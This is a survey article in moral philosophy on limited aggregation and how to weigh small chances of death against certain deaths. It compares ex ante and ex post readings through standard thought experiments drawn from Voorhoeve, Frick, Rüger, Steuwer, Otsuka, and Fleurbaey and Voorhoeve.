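# Limited Aggregation and Small Chances of Death

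## Competing claims, relevance and the question risk raises

Limited aggregation is a view in moral philosophy about whom to help when it is impossible to help everyone. To aggregate is to add up the harms or benefits to different people and weigh the total against what someone else stands to lose. Under limited aggregation, many people's smaller losses can together outweigh one person's larger loss, but only if each smaller loss is large enough to be relevant to the larger one. For example, enough lost limbs can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. Some philosophers call this view partial aggregation.

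Defenders of limited aggregation developed the view for cases in which the rescuer knows what will happen to each person. In most real decisions, the outcomes are uncertain. For example, a government that pays for pandemic preparations instead of surgery leaves some patients to a certain death but slightly lowers everyone's chance of dying in a pandemic that may never come. People put up with slight chances of death every day, as they do with headaches, but death is the worst thing that can happen to most people. Philosophers disagree about which of these facts should determine whether a slight chance of death is relevant to a certain death.

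### Three choices under certainty

Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* describes three cases in which a rescuer must choose between saving a man called Xavier from death and helping a group of other people. In Life for Headaches, the rescuer could spare each member of a multitude a minor, passing headache. In Life for Legs, the rescuer could save each member of the group from losing their legs. In Life for Lives, the rescuer could save 100 people from death. In all three cases, nobody is to blame, and everyone starts out equally well off and has equally much to live for.

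| Choice | Full aggregation | No aggregation | Limited aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier's life or headaches | Spare the headaches, if there are enough | Save Xavier | Save Xavier, however many headaches there are |
| Xavier's life or legs | Save the legs, if there are enough | Save Xavier | Save the legs, if there are enough |
| Xavier's life or 100 lives | Save the 100 | The numbers give no reason to prefer the 100 | Save the 100 |

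Full aggregation is the view that harms and benefits always add up, whatever their size. No aggregation is the view that they never do, so the rescuer should help whoever has the most at stake. In Life for Lives everyone has the same at stake, so on this view the number of people in the larger group does not strengthen the case for saving them. Some philosophers would settle such a case by lottery, and some of those would weight the lottery by the numbers on each side.

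Most people find something hard to accept in each view. Full aggregation implies that Xavier should die so that a large enough crowd can avoid headaches. Opponents object that nobody suffers the total harm of the headaches, since each member of the crowd has only a headache, whereas Xavier loses his life. They say full aggregation fails to respect the separateness of persons. The no-aggregation view, however, gives a rescuer no way to prefer sparing a million people a broken left leg to sparing one person two broken legs, as Francis (2024) points out in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*.

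Some evidence suggests that the mixed pattern of answers is common. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve (2015) reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students in London and subscribers to a European philosophy mailing list. Of these, 63.9 per cent thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a young adult's death but that no number of day-long mild headaches could. A further 31.2 per cent thought that no number of either could, and 4.1 per cent thought that enough of either could. The sample is a poor guide to the public, and Voorhoeve suspects that it overrepresents people with a prior interest in aggregation.

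### Aggregate Relevant Claims

The most widely discussed version of limited aggregation is Aggregate Relevant Claims, which Voorhoeve (2014) presents in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* Its basic unit is the claim, which is a person's moral call on someone else to spare them a harm or give them a benefit, based only on the claimant's own interests. The view has five steps.

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim on the rescuer's help.
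2. Claims compete when the rescuer cannot satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more the help would raise the person's well-being, and the worse off the person would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant if, and only if, it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
5. The rescuer should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, with each claim counting in proportion to its strength.

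Suppose that a claim against death has a strength of 100, a claim against losing one's legs 20, and a claim against a headache 0.01, and that 20 is close enough to 100 to be relevant but 0.01 is not. Six people who would otherwise lose their legs have claims totalling 120, which is more than Xavier's 100, so the rescuer should help the six. The claims of a million people with headaches would total 10,000, but the fourth step removes these claims before the fifth step adds anything up, so only Xavier's claim is left.

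The outcome therefore depends on which claims count as relevant. Voorhoeve decides this with a test about what people owe to strangers. The rescuer imagines being one of the people with the weaker claim, and caring as much about her own well-being and as little about strangers as morality allows. Her claim is relevant if she may then put it ahead of one stranger's stronger claim, and irrelevant if she would have a duty to let the stranger go first.

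Suppose someone is about to become paraplegic and owns the means either to prevent this or to cure a stranger's fatal illness. Curing the stranger would be admirable, but most people think she may look after herself, so paraplegia is relevant to death. If she faced only a headache, she would not be permitted to let the stranger die to avoid it, so a headache is irrelevant. Lazar restates this as a duty of rescue and cautions that the test concerns whether she must forgo a benefit, not whether she must inflict the injury on herself, which is harder to demand.

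The test rests on the idea that a person has no ground for complaint when a rescuer passes over a claim that she herself would have had to give up. If this is true of each person in a crowd individually, they must all agree that the stronger claim comes first. Voorhoeve, in *Why sore throats don’t aggregate against a life, but arms do*, traces this idea to Frances Kamm, who argued that each of us has a duty to suffer a sore throat to save another person's life, and that sore throats therefore never add up against a life. The two still disagree about which claims can together outweigh a life. Kamm has written that even 10,000 people's claims to escape paraplegia could not outweigh one person's claim to live. Voorhoeve calls this absurd as advice to a health service, and it seems hard to reconcile with Kamm's belief that a person may save herself from paraplegia rather than save a stranger's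 life.

The test compares one person with one other person. Francis makes this a formal requirement, the individualist restriction, which says that the strength and relevance of a claim must depend on comparisons between single persons, never on how many others share the claim. Numbers matter only when the rescuer adds up the relevant claims. The restriction is weaker than T. M. Scanlon's similar one, which requires that individual comparisons also settle which side wins.

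Limited aggregation has critics even where there is no risk. Some object that, in a choice among three or more groups, a rescuer who follows the view may prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, considers groups whose members face different harms, and finds that the fourth step is ambiguous. Suppose that one group contains people who will die and people who will suffer a mild impairment, while everyone in the other group will suffer a severe impairment. Suppose too that a mild impairment is relevant to a severe one but not to death. The mild impairments count if the rescuer compares each claim only with the strongest claim on the opposite side, but not if the rescuer compares it with the strongest claim in the whole choice. Tomlin argues that both rules lead to bad results. The problem does not arise when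 everyone on a given side faces the same harm, as in most of the cases that philosophers use to study risk.

### Eight million New Yorkers and one hundred Texans

Voorhoeve limits his discussion to decisions under certainty. Francis gives a case that involves risk. A rescuer can either save one hundred Texans from certain death or remove a one-in-ten-thousand chance that eight million New Yorkers will die, but not both. The rescuer knows all of these people by name.

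A supporter of full aggregation can begin with the expected deaths, which are the number of deaths in each possible outcome times the probability of that outcome, summed over all outcomes. This gives 800 for New York (eight million divided by ten thousand) and 100 for Texas, so on the simplest form of full aggregation the rescuer should protect New York. Someone who gives extra weight to the people with the worst prospects might disagree, since no one's prospects are worse than a Texan's. On no aggregation the rescuer should presumably save the Texans, because each of them has far more to fear than any New Yorker.

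Limited aggregation gives no usable answer yet. The third step measures a claim by how much better off the person would be with help than without it, and the rescuer does not know this for any New Yorker. Each New Yorker has as much at stake as each Texan if the disaster is going to happen, and nothing at stake if it is not. This may correctly describe what would be best in fact, but it cannot guide a rescuer who has to choose before finding out whether the disaster will happen.

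There are two obvious ways to fill the gap. One is to discount each New Yorker's claim by the probability of death. On the invented scale, a claim of 100 divided by ten thousand gives 0.01, the same as a headache. If a harm of that size is irrelevant to a certain death, none of the eight million claims counts, and the rescuer should save the Texans. The other way is to treat each New Yorker's claim as relevant because the harm risked is death. The rescuer can then add the claims up, and even at 0.01 each they come to 80,000, against 10,000 for the Texans, which favors helping the New Yorkers.

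The duty-of-rescue test does not settle this by itself, because its result depends on how we describe what the New Yorker would give up for the stranger, and that description is in dispute. It is plausible that a person should accept a one-in-ten-thousand chance of death to save someone who will otherwise certainly die, but not that she should accept death.

A supporter of limited aggregation must also discount for probability somewhere. Lazar observes that every drive to the shops carries some chance of killing an innocent person, and that it would be absurd to treat that chance as a certain death. A person may run the risk just to buy popcorn and chocolate. The two main readings of limited aggregation differ over where probability enters the theory.

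### Prospects, outcomes and a small lottery

On the ex ante reading, the strength of a person's claim depends on how much an act would change their expected well-being, which is the average of how well they would fare in each possible outcome, weighted by probability. A small chance of death lowers this average only slightly, so it gives the person only a weak claim. On the ex post reading, claims are based on the harms people would suffer in the possible outcomes. If an act is certain to kill someone, this reading implies a strong claim against it, even if nobody can yet tell who will die.

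Suppose ten people each hold one ticket in a lottery, and the holder of the single ticket drawn will die. A rescuer can either stop the lottery or save an eleventh person, Maria, from losing a leg. On the ex ante reading, each ticket holder has a claim to be spared a one-in-ten chance of death. On the ex post reading, someone dies whichever ticket is drawn, so a full claim against death competes with Maria's claim to keep her leg. Supporters of the ex ante reading mostly appeal to what one could justify to each ticket holder, given that holder's own prospects. Supporters of the ex post reading reply that the person who dies will be as real as Maria.

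The death in this lottery is a statistical death, because the rescuer knows that someone in the group will die but not who. It would be an identified death if the organiser had announced beforehand that Ann would be the victim. In an intermediate case, the organiser has already drawn the ticket and sealed it in an envelope, so the victim is a definite person whom nobody can name. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, argues that this case belongs with identified deaths, because someone already faces certain death, whereas before a truly random draw no one does.

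Lotteries can also expose people to the same chance of death in different ways. Suppose the organiser gives each of the ten people a separate ten-sided die, and each person dies if their own die shows a one. These risks are independent. If the organiser instead rolls one die for the whole group, and a one kills all ten, the risk is shared, and either everyone dies or no one does.

| Arrangement | Each person's chance of death | Expected deaths | Chance that someone dies | Chance that all ten die |
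|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ticket out of ten | 1 in 10 | 1 | Certain | None |
| A separate die for each person | 1 in 10 | 1 | About 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| One die for the whole group | 1 in 10 | 1 | 10% | 10% |

To an ex ante reader these arrangements are alike, because each person's chance of death is the same in all of them. An ex post reader has to look at the remaining columns, and it is less clear what to do with them. Steuwer asks what it can mean for a theory of risk to be concerned with outcomes when nobody knows the outcome. He discusses the philosopher Michael Otsuka's case in which forty million Californians each stand under a gun with an independent one-in-forty-million chance of firing. There is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them dies, and a 26 per cent chance that at least two do. Some ex post theorists would anticipate a victim's claim only where a death is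 guaranteed, which it is not here. Others would count the claim of whoever turns out worst off, but reduce it by the 37 per cent chance that nobody is hurt.

The New Yorkers face a shared risk, with a 1 in 10,000 chance that they all die and otherwise no deaths. The expected number of deaths is 800, but that is not a possible outcome. Unlike in the ticket lottery, the rescuer knows in advance who the victims would be, but not whether there will be any. Someone who takes the ex ante view can judge the strength of a New Yorker's claim from the 1 in 10,000 risk alone, while someone who takes the ex post view must first decide whether a small chance that anyone dies also weakens the claims of the eight million possible victims.

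## Measuring a claim by each person's own chance of death

Johann Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) gives the best-developed defence of the ex ante reading. Frick works within contractualism, Scanlon's view that an act is right only if the agent could justify it to each person it affects. Contractualists of this kind satisfy the strongest single claim instead of adding claims up, and use numbers only to break ties. Frick keeps this rule but measures the claims ex ante. A supporter of limited aggregation can use the same measure in the third step of Aggregate Relevant Claims, and then add up the relevant ones.

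Scanlon originally measured claims by outcomes. Rüger (2018) notes in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that Scanlon has since changed his position, crediting an earlier version of Frick's paper. Rüger thinks the change was a mistake, and much of the later argument relies on his variations on Frick's examples.

### A million children and three vaccines

In Frick's main example, a virus will kill one million children unless they receive a vaccine. The government can produce only one of three possible vaccines.

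- Vaccine 1 saves every child, but the virus leaves each of them with one permanently paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of getting no protection and dying. The risks are independent.
- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed and does nothing for the other 1,000, whom doctors can already name because they carry a particular gene.

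Vaccines 2 and 3 have the same expected number of deaths, 1,000. The chance that nobody dies under Vaccine 2 is less than one in 10<sup>434</sup>. Frick nevertheless prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3. He begins his argument for Vaccine 2 by considering a single child.

1. If Ann were the only child at risk, the government should give her whichever vaccine is better for her in expectation. Suppose that a life in full health is worth 10 to her, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 then gives her 8, and Vaccine 2 gives her 9.99 (0.999 times 10), so she should get Vaccine 2.
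2. Suppose that a second child has the same prospects as Ann, and that treating him takes nothing away from her. Their interests do not conflict, so what is right for each of them alone is right for both.
3. The same is true of a third child, and of every further child up to the millionth.
4. The government should therefore choose Vaccine 2 for all of them. Whatever happens, it can tell each family that it did what was best for their child, given what it knew.

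Any value below 9.99 would give the same result as 8. The argument supports the ex ante Pareto principle, under which the agent should choose an option if it gives every person higher expected well-being than any other option does.

Critics dispute the move from one child to a million. Suppose Vaccine 2 fails because of some undetected gene. Then there is already a child whom Vaccine 2 will kill and Vaccine 1 would save, and a guardian who knew all the facts would refuse Vaccine 2 for that child. Even without these facts, a guardian of all the children knows that one of them is in this position. Steuwer, drawing on work by Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, accepts that imagined consent counts for little if people would give it only out of ignorance. He thinks Frick's argument survives where the failures are truly random, because then even someone who knew everything about every child would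 favour the gamble.

Another question is what the government owes the families of the children who die. Endörfer (2025) argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that ex ante contractualism has trouble explaining why the victims of useful but risky activities should receive compensation.

### When people's interests conflict

The ex ante Pareto principle gives no guidance when an option is better for one person and worse for another. Frick discusses a miner called Jones, who will die underground unless his employer pays for a rescue. The employer could instead spend the money on safety improvements that would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent for each of 100 other miners. The improvements would save two lives in expectation, and the rescue would save one.

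Frick first compares Jones with one other miner, Bob. Saving Jones from certain death seems clearly more important than cutting Bob's risk by two percentage points. Adding 99 more miners in Bob's position does not change Bob's own prospects, so it cannot strengthen his claim. Each of the 100 therefore has a weaker claim than Jones, and a contractualist who does not add claims together must rescue Jones.

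Under limited aggregation, the answer depends on how strong a claim must be to count as relevant. If a claim to avoid certain death has a strength of 100, a claim to a two-percentage-point cut in the risk of death has a strength of 2. If 2 is enough to be relevant, the hundred claims add up to 200, which is more than Jones's 100, and the employer should make the mine safer. If 2 is too little, the hundred claims are not counted and the employer should save Jones.

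Frick accuses his ex post opponents of adding claims up without admitting it. They give a full claim to "whoever turns out to die", but that phrase refers to different miners in different possible outcomes, and no actual miner faces anything like certain death. Rüger replies that this kind of adding is less objectionable than adding headaches, because many small risks of death can result in one person's death, whereas nobody suffers the sum of many people's headaches.

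### Procedures with several stages

A principle that permits whatever is in everyone's expected interest can permit some ugly policies. Frick's example is medical experimentation. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a disease will kill one person in a thousand, and that doctors could find a cure by performing lethal experiments on one person chosen at random from a million. Before the draw, the plan is in everyone's expected interest, because it cuts each person's chance of death from one in a thousand to one in a million.

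Frick blocks this result with his Decomposition Test. As Steuwer describes it, the test requires an agent to be able to justify each separate act to each person at the time of acting, not just the policy as a whole at the outset. Drawing the name passes the test, but carrying out the experiments fails because by then one person faces certain death while everyone else faces a one-in-a-thousand risk. Vaccine 2 passes because the programme breaks down into a million injections, each in the interest of the child who receives it.

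Under this test, the ex ante Pareto principle no longer holds for policies made up of several acts. The experiments are in everyone's expected interest when the doctors announce the plan, yet the doctors are not permitted to carry it out. The result also seems to depend on how many acts there are. If the doctors had a machine that drew the name and performed the experiment at the press of a single button, they would have only one act to justify, and everyone would still stand to gain when they pressed the button.

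### One man against eight hundred

The most common objection to the ex ante reading is that it gives far too much priority to identified people. Francis imagines an indeterministic lottery that will select 800 of the eight million New Yorkers to die. Before the draw, a rescuer must choose between saving the 800 people who will be selected, whoever they are, and saving Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of death, as in the choice between New York and Texas, so each has a claim no stronger than a claim against a headache. If such claims are irrelevant to Ted's, the rescuer must save him and let 800 people die.

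This result depends on the size of the pool. If the lottery had picked its 800 victims from only 1,600 people, each would have faced an even chance of death and had a claim of 50, which is surely relevant to Ted's 100. Their claims would have totaled 80,000, and Ted would have lost. Both lotteries kill 800 people, but spreading the risk over more people makes each claim too small to be relevant, so the deaths are not counted against Ted's claim.

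Francis accepts that it may matter morally that Ted is doomed while each New Yorker has an excellent chance of survival, but he denies that this can matter enough to justify saving one person instead of 800. He then imagines a lottery that will pick one trillion victims from a quintillion inhabitants of Andromeda, all with the same moral status as human beings. We can save either the victims or Ted's left hand. Each Andromedan's chance of death is one in a million, which is presumably irrelevant to the loss of a hand, so the ex ante reading favours saving the hand.

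In a smaller case from Joe Horton's 2017 paper *Aggregation, Complaints, and Risk*, a villain will either cut off one captive's hand or kill ten people selected at random from ten billion others, and someone else has to decide which. Each of the ten billion has a one-in-a-billion chance of death, so on the ex ante reading the decision-maker should protect the hand. Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, uses this case to show that the problem is more than an uncomfortable intuition.

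Rüger then considers each possible outcome. If the decision-maker protects the hand, a particular group of ten people will die. Whichever group it is, a contractualist who had known their names beforehand would have given up the hand to save them. A contractualist decision-maker therefore knows before the draw that she will wish she had chosen differently, whatever the result. Rüger thinks any plausible theory must respect a principle he calls Weak Stochastic Dominance, according to which we ought to choose one option over another if we ought to choose every possible outcome of the first over every possible outcome of the second.

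A defender of the ex ante reading can reply that Frick's view of the vaccines already conflicts with Rüger's principle, if we ignore the minute chance that Vaccine 2 kills no one. Frick would choose Vaccine 1 if he knew which 1,000 children would otherwise die, whoever they were, yet he prefers Vaccine 2 when nobody knows. Anyone persuaded by the vaccine argument therefore has a reason to reject the principle that doesn't depend on the villain case. The reply does not make it easier to accept ten deaths for the sake of a hand, and Rüger says that the two cases elicit opposite intuitions.

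### Reasons of well-being

Defenders of the ex ante reading noticed the problem early. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, concedes that ex ante contractualism may not fit all our moral intuitions and may not supply a complete ethics of risk. Frick makes a similar concession about a larger version of the mine case. If there are 1,000 other miners instead of 100, the safety work saves twenty lives in expectation, and ex ante contractualism still requires the employer to rescue Jones. Frick thinks this goes too far. He does not commit to twenty as the point at which the employer should choose the safety work over rescuing Jones, but he is sure there is such a point.

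His solution is pluralist. Claims give the agent what he calls reasons of equity, which usually favour the identified person. The agent also has reasons of well-being, which come from how an act affects people's lives, whoever those people turn out to be. When enough lives are at stake, these can outweigh reasons of equity, so a pluralist can agree that Ted has the strongest claim and still save the 800.

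Lazar objects that reasons of well-being must not add up freely. Suppose they do, and that a death counts for 100 and a headache for 0.01. Sparing 800 people from death then counts for 80,000, which may well be enough to outweigh both Ted's loss and his stronger claim. But sparing eight million people a headache also counts for 80,000. If the first total can outweigh Ted's life, so can the second, and the pluralist must accept the conclusion that limited aggregation was meant to avoid. Giving reasons of equity more weight only increases the number of headaches needed.

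Frick recognises that reasons of well-being must exclude headaches. Francis argues that anyone who found a way to let the 800 deaths add up but not the headaches would already have a version of limited aggregation that handles risk, and so would have little need for the separate reasons of equity. This last step seems too quick. Frick wants the employer to save Jones when the alternative is two expected deaths but not when it is some larger number, and a theory that treated identified and statistical deaths exactly alike would give Jones no such priority. The two sides disagree about whether he deserves any. But Francis is right that most of the work remains to be done, because Frick has not explained which harms can add up under risk and which cannot.

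Rüger instead objects that rival theories can give the same reply. A contractualist who judges by outcomes could say that Vaccine 1 satisfies the strongest claim, but that a million paralysed legs are too great a loss of well-being to ignore, and so choose Vaccine 2. If either theory can appeal to outside reasons whenever it gives a bad answer, the examples no longer help us decide between them.

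### What happens when the names are missing

Rüger's main argument against Frick concerns cases in which the victims' fate is already settled and only their identities are unknown. He alters Vaccine 3 so that the government has tested all the children and found that exactly 1,000 carry the fatal gene, but a computer failure has destroyed the record of which children they are. As far as anyone can tell, each child has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed, as with Vaccine 2. By Frick's argument, the government may use Vaccine 3 once the record is lost, but not while it still has the record.

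Frick discusses a similar case, in which a test could identify the children but would be very expensive, and he accepts that the government may go ahead without the test. Rüger thinks the list should make no difference. He imagines two vaccines of this kind, each fatal to a different group of 1,000 unknown children. The vaccines are equally good, so the government picks one at random. Technicians then recover the list of children whom the chosen vaccine would kill. Switching to the other vaccine would then be arbitrary, since it would only save one group of children at the expense of another. Rüger concludes that learning the names does not make a vaccine worse.

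His second case involves 26 hostages in glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. A villain will either fire at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or fire at the 25 heavy ones, which will stop the bullets but shatter, permanently disfiguring each occupant. Rüger puts a disfigured life at 9.5 on the scale from 0 to 10. If everyone can see that a woman called Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists will save her life and accept the disfigurements.

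Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody, including the hostages, knows who is in which. Each hostage's expected well-being is about 9.52 if the villain fires at the 25 heavy boxes and about 9.62 if he fires at the ordinary box. Firing at the ordinary box is therefore in every hostage's expected interest, even though the bullet will kill the person inside, and the ex ante Pareto principle requires the decision-maker to choose it.

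The answer also depends on the number of hostages. With 20 people in heavy boxes, the two options are equally good for everyone in expectation. With fewer than 20, the ex ante reading protects the person in the ordinary box, and with more than 20 it does not, even though no one's suffering would change. Frick calls this counting the numbers without aggregating. Rüger regards it as the aggregation that contractualists set out to avoid, since one person dies to spare many others a much smaller harm. Appealing to reasons of well-being does not avoid this result, because 25 losses of 0.5 add up to 12.5, which is more than the 10 that one person loses by dying.

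A defender could object that one particular hostage is in the ordinary box from the start, so firing at it was never in everyone's interest. Rüger replies that Frick cannot say this, because it is also settled from the start which children have the fatal gene. Frick still allows the government to treat their deaths as a small risk to everyone when finding them would cost too much.

### Discounting by objective chance

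Steuwer starts from the reply that Frick cannot use. He keeps the ex ante reading but changes the kind of probability involved, discounting claims only by objective chance and never by ignorance. Before someone tosses a coin, it has an objective chance of one half of landing heads. Once it has landed and she has covered it with her hand, she may still call the odds even, but that now describes only her ignorance.

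Steuwer illustrates the difference with two cases. In both, the US government can release a hazard over Florida, where it will cost a man named Bob his leg, or over California, where it will kill one of forty million people. In the first case, the Californian victim would be the one person with a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is, but that person is certain to die if the hazard is released there, and so has a full claim, which outweighs Bob's. In the second case, a truly random process would pick the victim. Each Californian faces only a one-in-forty-million chance of death, so Steuwer would release the hazard over California and save Bob's leg.

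The same distinction can be applied to the cases that divide Frick and his critics.

| Case | Highest risk of death anyone faces, judged by what the agent knows | Highest risk of death anyone faces, judged by objective chance |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 2, with truly random failures | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Vaccine 3, with the list of names | Certain | Certain |
| Vaccine 3, with the list destroyed | 1 in 1,000 | Certain |
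| Hostages in opaque boxes | 1 in 26 | Certain |
| Lottery among the New Yorkers | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Steuwer's version therefore avoids both of Rüger's objections. Losing the list no longer makes Vaccine 3 acceptable, and the person in the ordinary box has a full claim to live whether or not the glass is transparent.

Steuwer ignores ignorance because contractualists care about whether an act is justifiable to each person, not whether anyone can find that person and explain it to them. "The Californian with the genetic predisposition" picks out one individual, and a name and date of birth would add nothing of moral importance, whereas "the Californian whom the wheel will kill" picks out nobody yet. If the government protects California, the wheel never spins, and Bob loses his leg for the sake of a person whose identity is never settled. Steuwer adds that no Californian would have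 been permitted to avoid so small a risk by letting Bob lose his leg. Each would have had to call him an ambulance, for instance, even if there was a similar chance that it would skid and kill her. So by the duty-of-rescue test, she has no complaint if the government puts Bob first.

He also thinks it is worse to doom someone than to expose them to bad luck. His example is a story about an Allied air base in the Second World War, told by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for it. Only one plane in four survived its missions. The commanders refused to load half the planes with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, and leave the other half at home, though this would have cut the death rate from 75 to 50 per cent. Steuwer imagines a version in which every pilot takes off without knowing whether his own plane carries the bombs. Given what the pilots know, each has better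 odds than before, even at take-off, so Frick's Decomposition Test does not rule the plan out. But half of them are objectively certain to die from the moment they board.

Some philosophers, including Rüger, doubt that objective chances exist, and Rüger considers it a weakness in a moral theory to depend on them. If the laws of physics fix everything in advance, every victim is doomed, and Steuwer's distinction seems to disappear. Steuwer answers that an event can be settled at the level of particles and still be open at the level at which people act. A person can choose to flip a coin, but not to flip it with exactly the force that makes it land heads. The history of the world, described in terms of people and coins, does not settle how the coin will land. On this view, most road deaths are matters of chance, while a fatal reaction to a vaccine may not be.

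This commits Steuwer to treating two equally deadly vaccines differently if one kills through random mutations and the other through an inherited gene. He accepts this because the second vaccine is certain to kill anyone with the gene who takes it.

But his version doesn't help the 800 New Yorkers, because the lottery that threatens them is truly random. Steuwer faces the same problem in his own example. If the wheel picks ten Californians instead of one, each person's risk is still only one in four million, and he would still save Bob's leg. He argues that describing this as a choice between a leg and ten lives begs the question, since it already assumes that outcomes are what matter. He describes it instead as a choice between one man's leg and a very small risk to each of forty million people. Francis replies that both descriptions are true, because millions of people do face a small risk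 and some of them will die.

Limited aggregation reduces the problem when the risks are large. Suppose a rescuer can either save one person for certain or toss an indeterministic coin to decide which of two other people to save. Steuwer thinks a 50 per cent chance of death is close enough to certain death to be relevant, so the two people's claims together equal the one person's. Given this tie, he thinks the rescuer should toss the coin, because it would be unfair to give one person all the chances.

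For very small risks, Steuwer falls back on a threshold. Many philosophers who believe in rights think it permissible to violate a right to prevent a catastrophe, and he suggests that enough statistical deaths could likewise override the claim of someone who is certain to die. Like Frick, he would then need to explain why enough headaches could not also override that claim.

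## Measuring a claim by the death that may follow

The ex post reading starts from the person who ends up dead or injured. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) quotes a case from Sophia Reibetanz (1998). One hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains an unexploded mine. One of them is certain to hit it and suffer a serious injury, but nobody knows which. Only one person in the village can work the mine detector, and if he goes out in the bad weather he will catch pneumonia. The injury is ten times as bad as the pneumonia.

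On the ex ante reading, each labourer has a 1 per cent chance of the injury, so each has a claim one-tenth as strong as the operator's claim to stay in bed. A contractualist who satisfies the strongest single claim must let the operator stay in bed. Under limited aggregation, the hundred claims could add up to ten times his, but only if a claim one-tenth as strong as his is strong enough to be relevant to it.

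Reibetanz argues that the unlucky labourer's objection should reflect the full injury, because we know that a labourer will suffer it, and not knowing which one has no moral importance.

### A claim for whoever turns out to die

In *Risking Life and Limb*, Otsuka turns this thought into a general rule that discounts a complaint against a harm by the chance that someone will suffer it, not by the chance that any particular person will. Steuwer defends objective chance using Otsuka's example of a choice between Bob's leg in Florida and an unknown Californian's life. Otsuka draws a different conclusion from the example and would protect the Californian even if a truly random wheel were to pick the victim.

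Steuwer explains Otsuka's reasoning by contrast with an example of Scanlon's. A worker in a television transmitter room is suffering extremely painful electric shocks, and the only way to free him is to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. However many millions are watching, no viewer loses more than fifteen minutes of football. Otsuka holds that the forty million small risks in California differ because together they amount to one flesh-and-blood person's death, even if there is no fact of the matter about who the victim would have been.

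Reibetanz applies her argument only where harm to someone is certain. Steuwer objects that this gives too much importance to remote possibilities. If a coin toss will harm one person on heads and another on tails, someone is bound to suffer, so Reibetanz would give that person a full complaint. But a coin can also land on its edge, and if nobody would suffer then, the harm is not certain and her argument no longer applies. Otsuka's rule avoids this sudden change, since a tiny chance that nobody suffers weakens the complaint only slightly.

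### What a fully informed rescuer would choose

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue for judging by outcomes without relying on giving a claim to "someone". Two ten-year-old boys, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. She can produce only one of two medicines, which both boys must take. The egalitarian medicine leaves both with considerably impaired vision. The risky medicine leaves one with full sight and the other with a severe impairment, and each boy is equally likely to be the one with full sight. Full sight is worth 1 to each boy, the considerable impairment 0.8 and the severe one 0.65.

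| Medicine | If chance favours Adam | If chance favours Bill | Each boy's expected well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky | Adam 1, Bill 0.65 | Adam 0.65, Bill 1 | 0.825 |

The risky medicine is better for both boys in expectation, so the ex ante Pareto principle favours it, but Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think Teresa should choose the other medicine.

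1. If Teresa knew that the risky medicine would favour Adam, she would choose the egalitarian one, because helping the boy who would do worst matters more than a slightly larger total.
2. If she knew that it would favour Bill, she would choose the egalitarian one for the same reason.
3. One of these must be the case, so she already knows what she would choose with full information.
4. Someone who knows that she would rightly prefer one option in every possible state of the world should prefer it now.

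The fourth step is their principle of full information. They add that Teresa should choose an option she would never regret over one she might regret, and that she should be indifferent now if she would be indifferent in every state.

One objection is that the risky medicine is fair, because each boy has an equal chance of full sight. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow for this by including the chance in the description of the outcome. Bill then ends up severely impaired but has had an even chance of perfect vision, which may be less unfair than if he had never had that chance. If that matters enough, Teresa may choose the risky medicine, but she would make the same choice whichever boy it favoured, so the principle still holds.

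Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply the argument to the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 recommendation against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49. The Task Force judged that for each woman the expected harms modestly outweighed the benefits. But routine screening would have helped the women who would otherwise have died early of undiagnosed cancer. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor acting as one woman's agent should not recommend a test whose expected harms to her outweigh its benefits. But they think public officials also have a duty towards those who end up worst off, and should not treat a slight expected advantage for everyone as decisive.

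A supporter of limited aggregation can use the principle without sharing their concern for equality. Rüger's argument about the captive's hand has the same form, and by similar reasoning, a rescuer should save the 800 New Yorkers in the lottery and let Ted die.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve point out that the principle does not apply when only one person's interests are at stake, or when everyone shares the same fate, because someone with full information would favour the gamble if it was going to succeed and the safe option if not. It therefore does not apply to the one-in-ten-thousand chance that all eight million New Yorkers will die.

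The principle is also sensitive to small changes in the case. In the lottery among ten people, the rescuer had to choose between preventing a certain death and saving Maria's leg. If there is also an eleventh ticket with no name on it, and the organiser draws it, nobody dies, and a rescuer who had known this would have saved Maria's leg. A fully informed rescuer would no longer make the same choice in every outcome, so the principle gives no answer, even though the chance of a death is still 91 per cent.

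### Three views about outcomes in which nobody dies

An ex post theory needs a rule for weighing outcomes in which people die against outcomes in which nobody does. Steuwer (2021), in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, distinguishes three views that could supply one. The someone's-claim view, which he finds in Otsuka, gives a claim to whoever fares worst in each outcome and discounts it by the chance that nobody comes to harm. The outcome-by-outcome view takes the claims that would be relevant in each possible outcome, weights them by the probability of that outcome and adds them up. The actual-victim view gives a full claim to anyone who will in fact die and none to anyone who will be safe.

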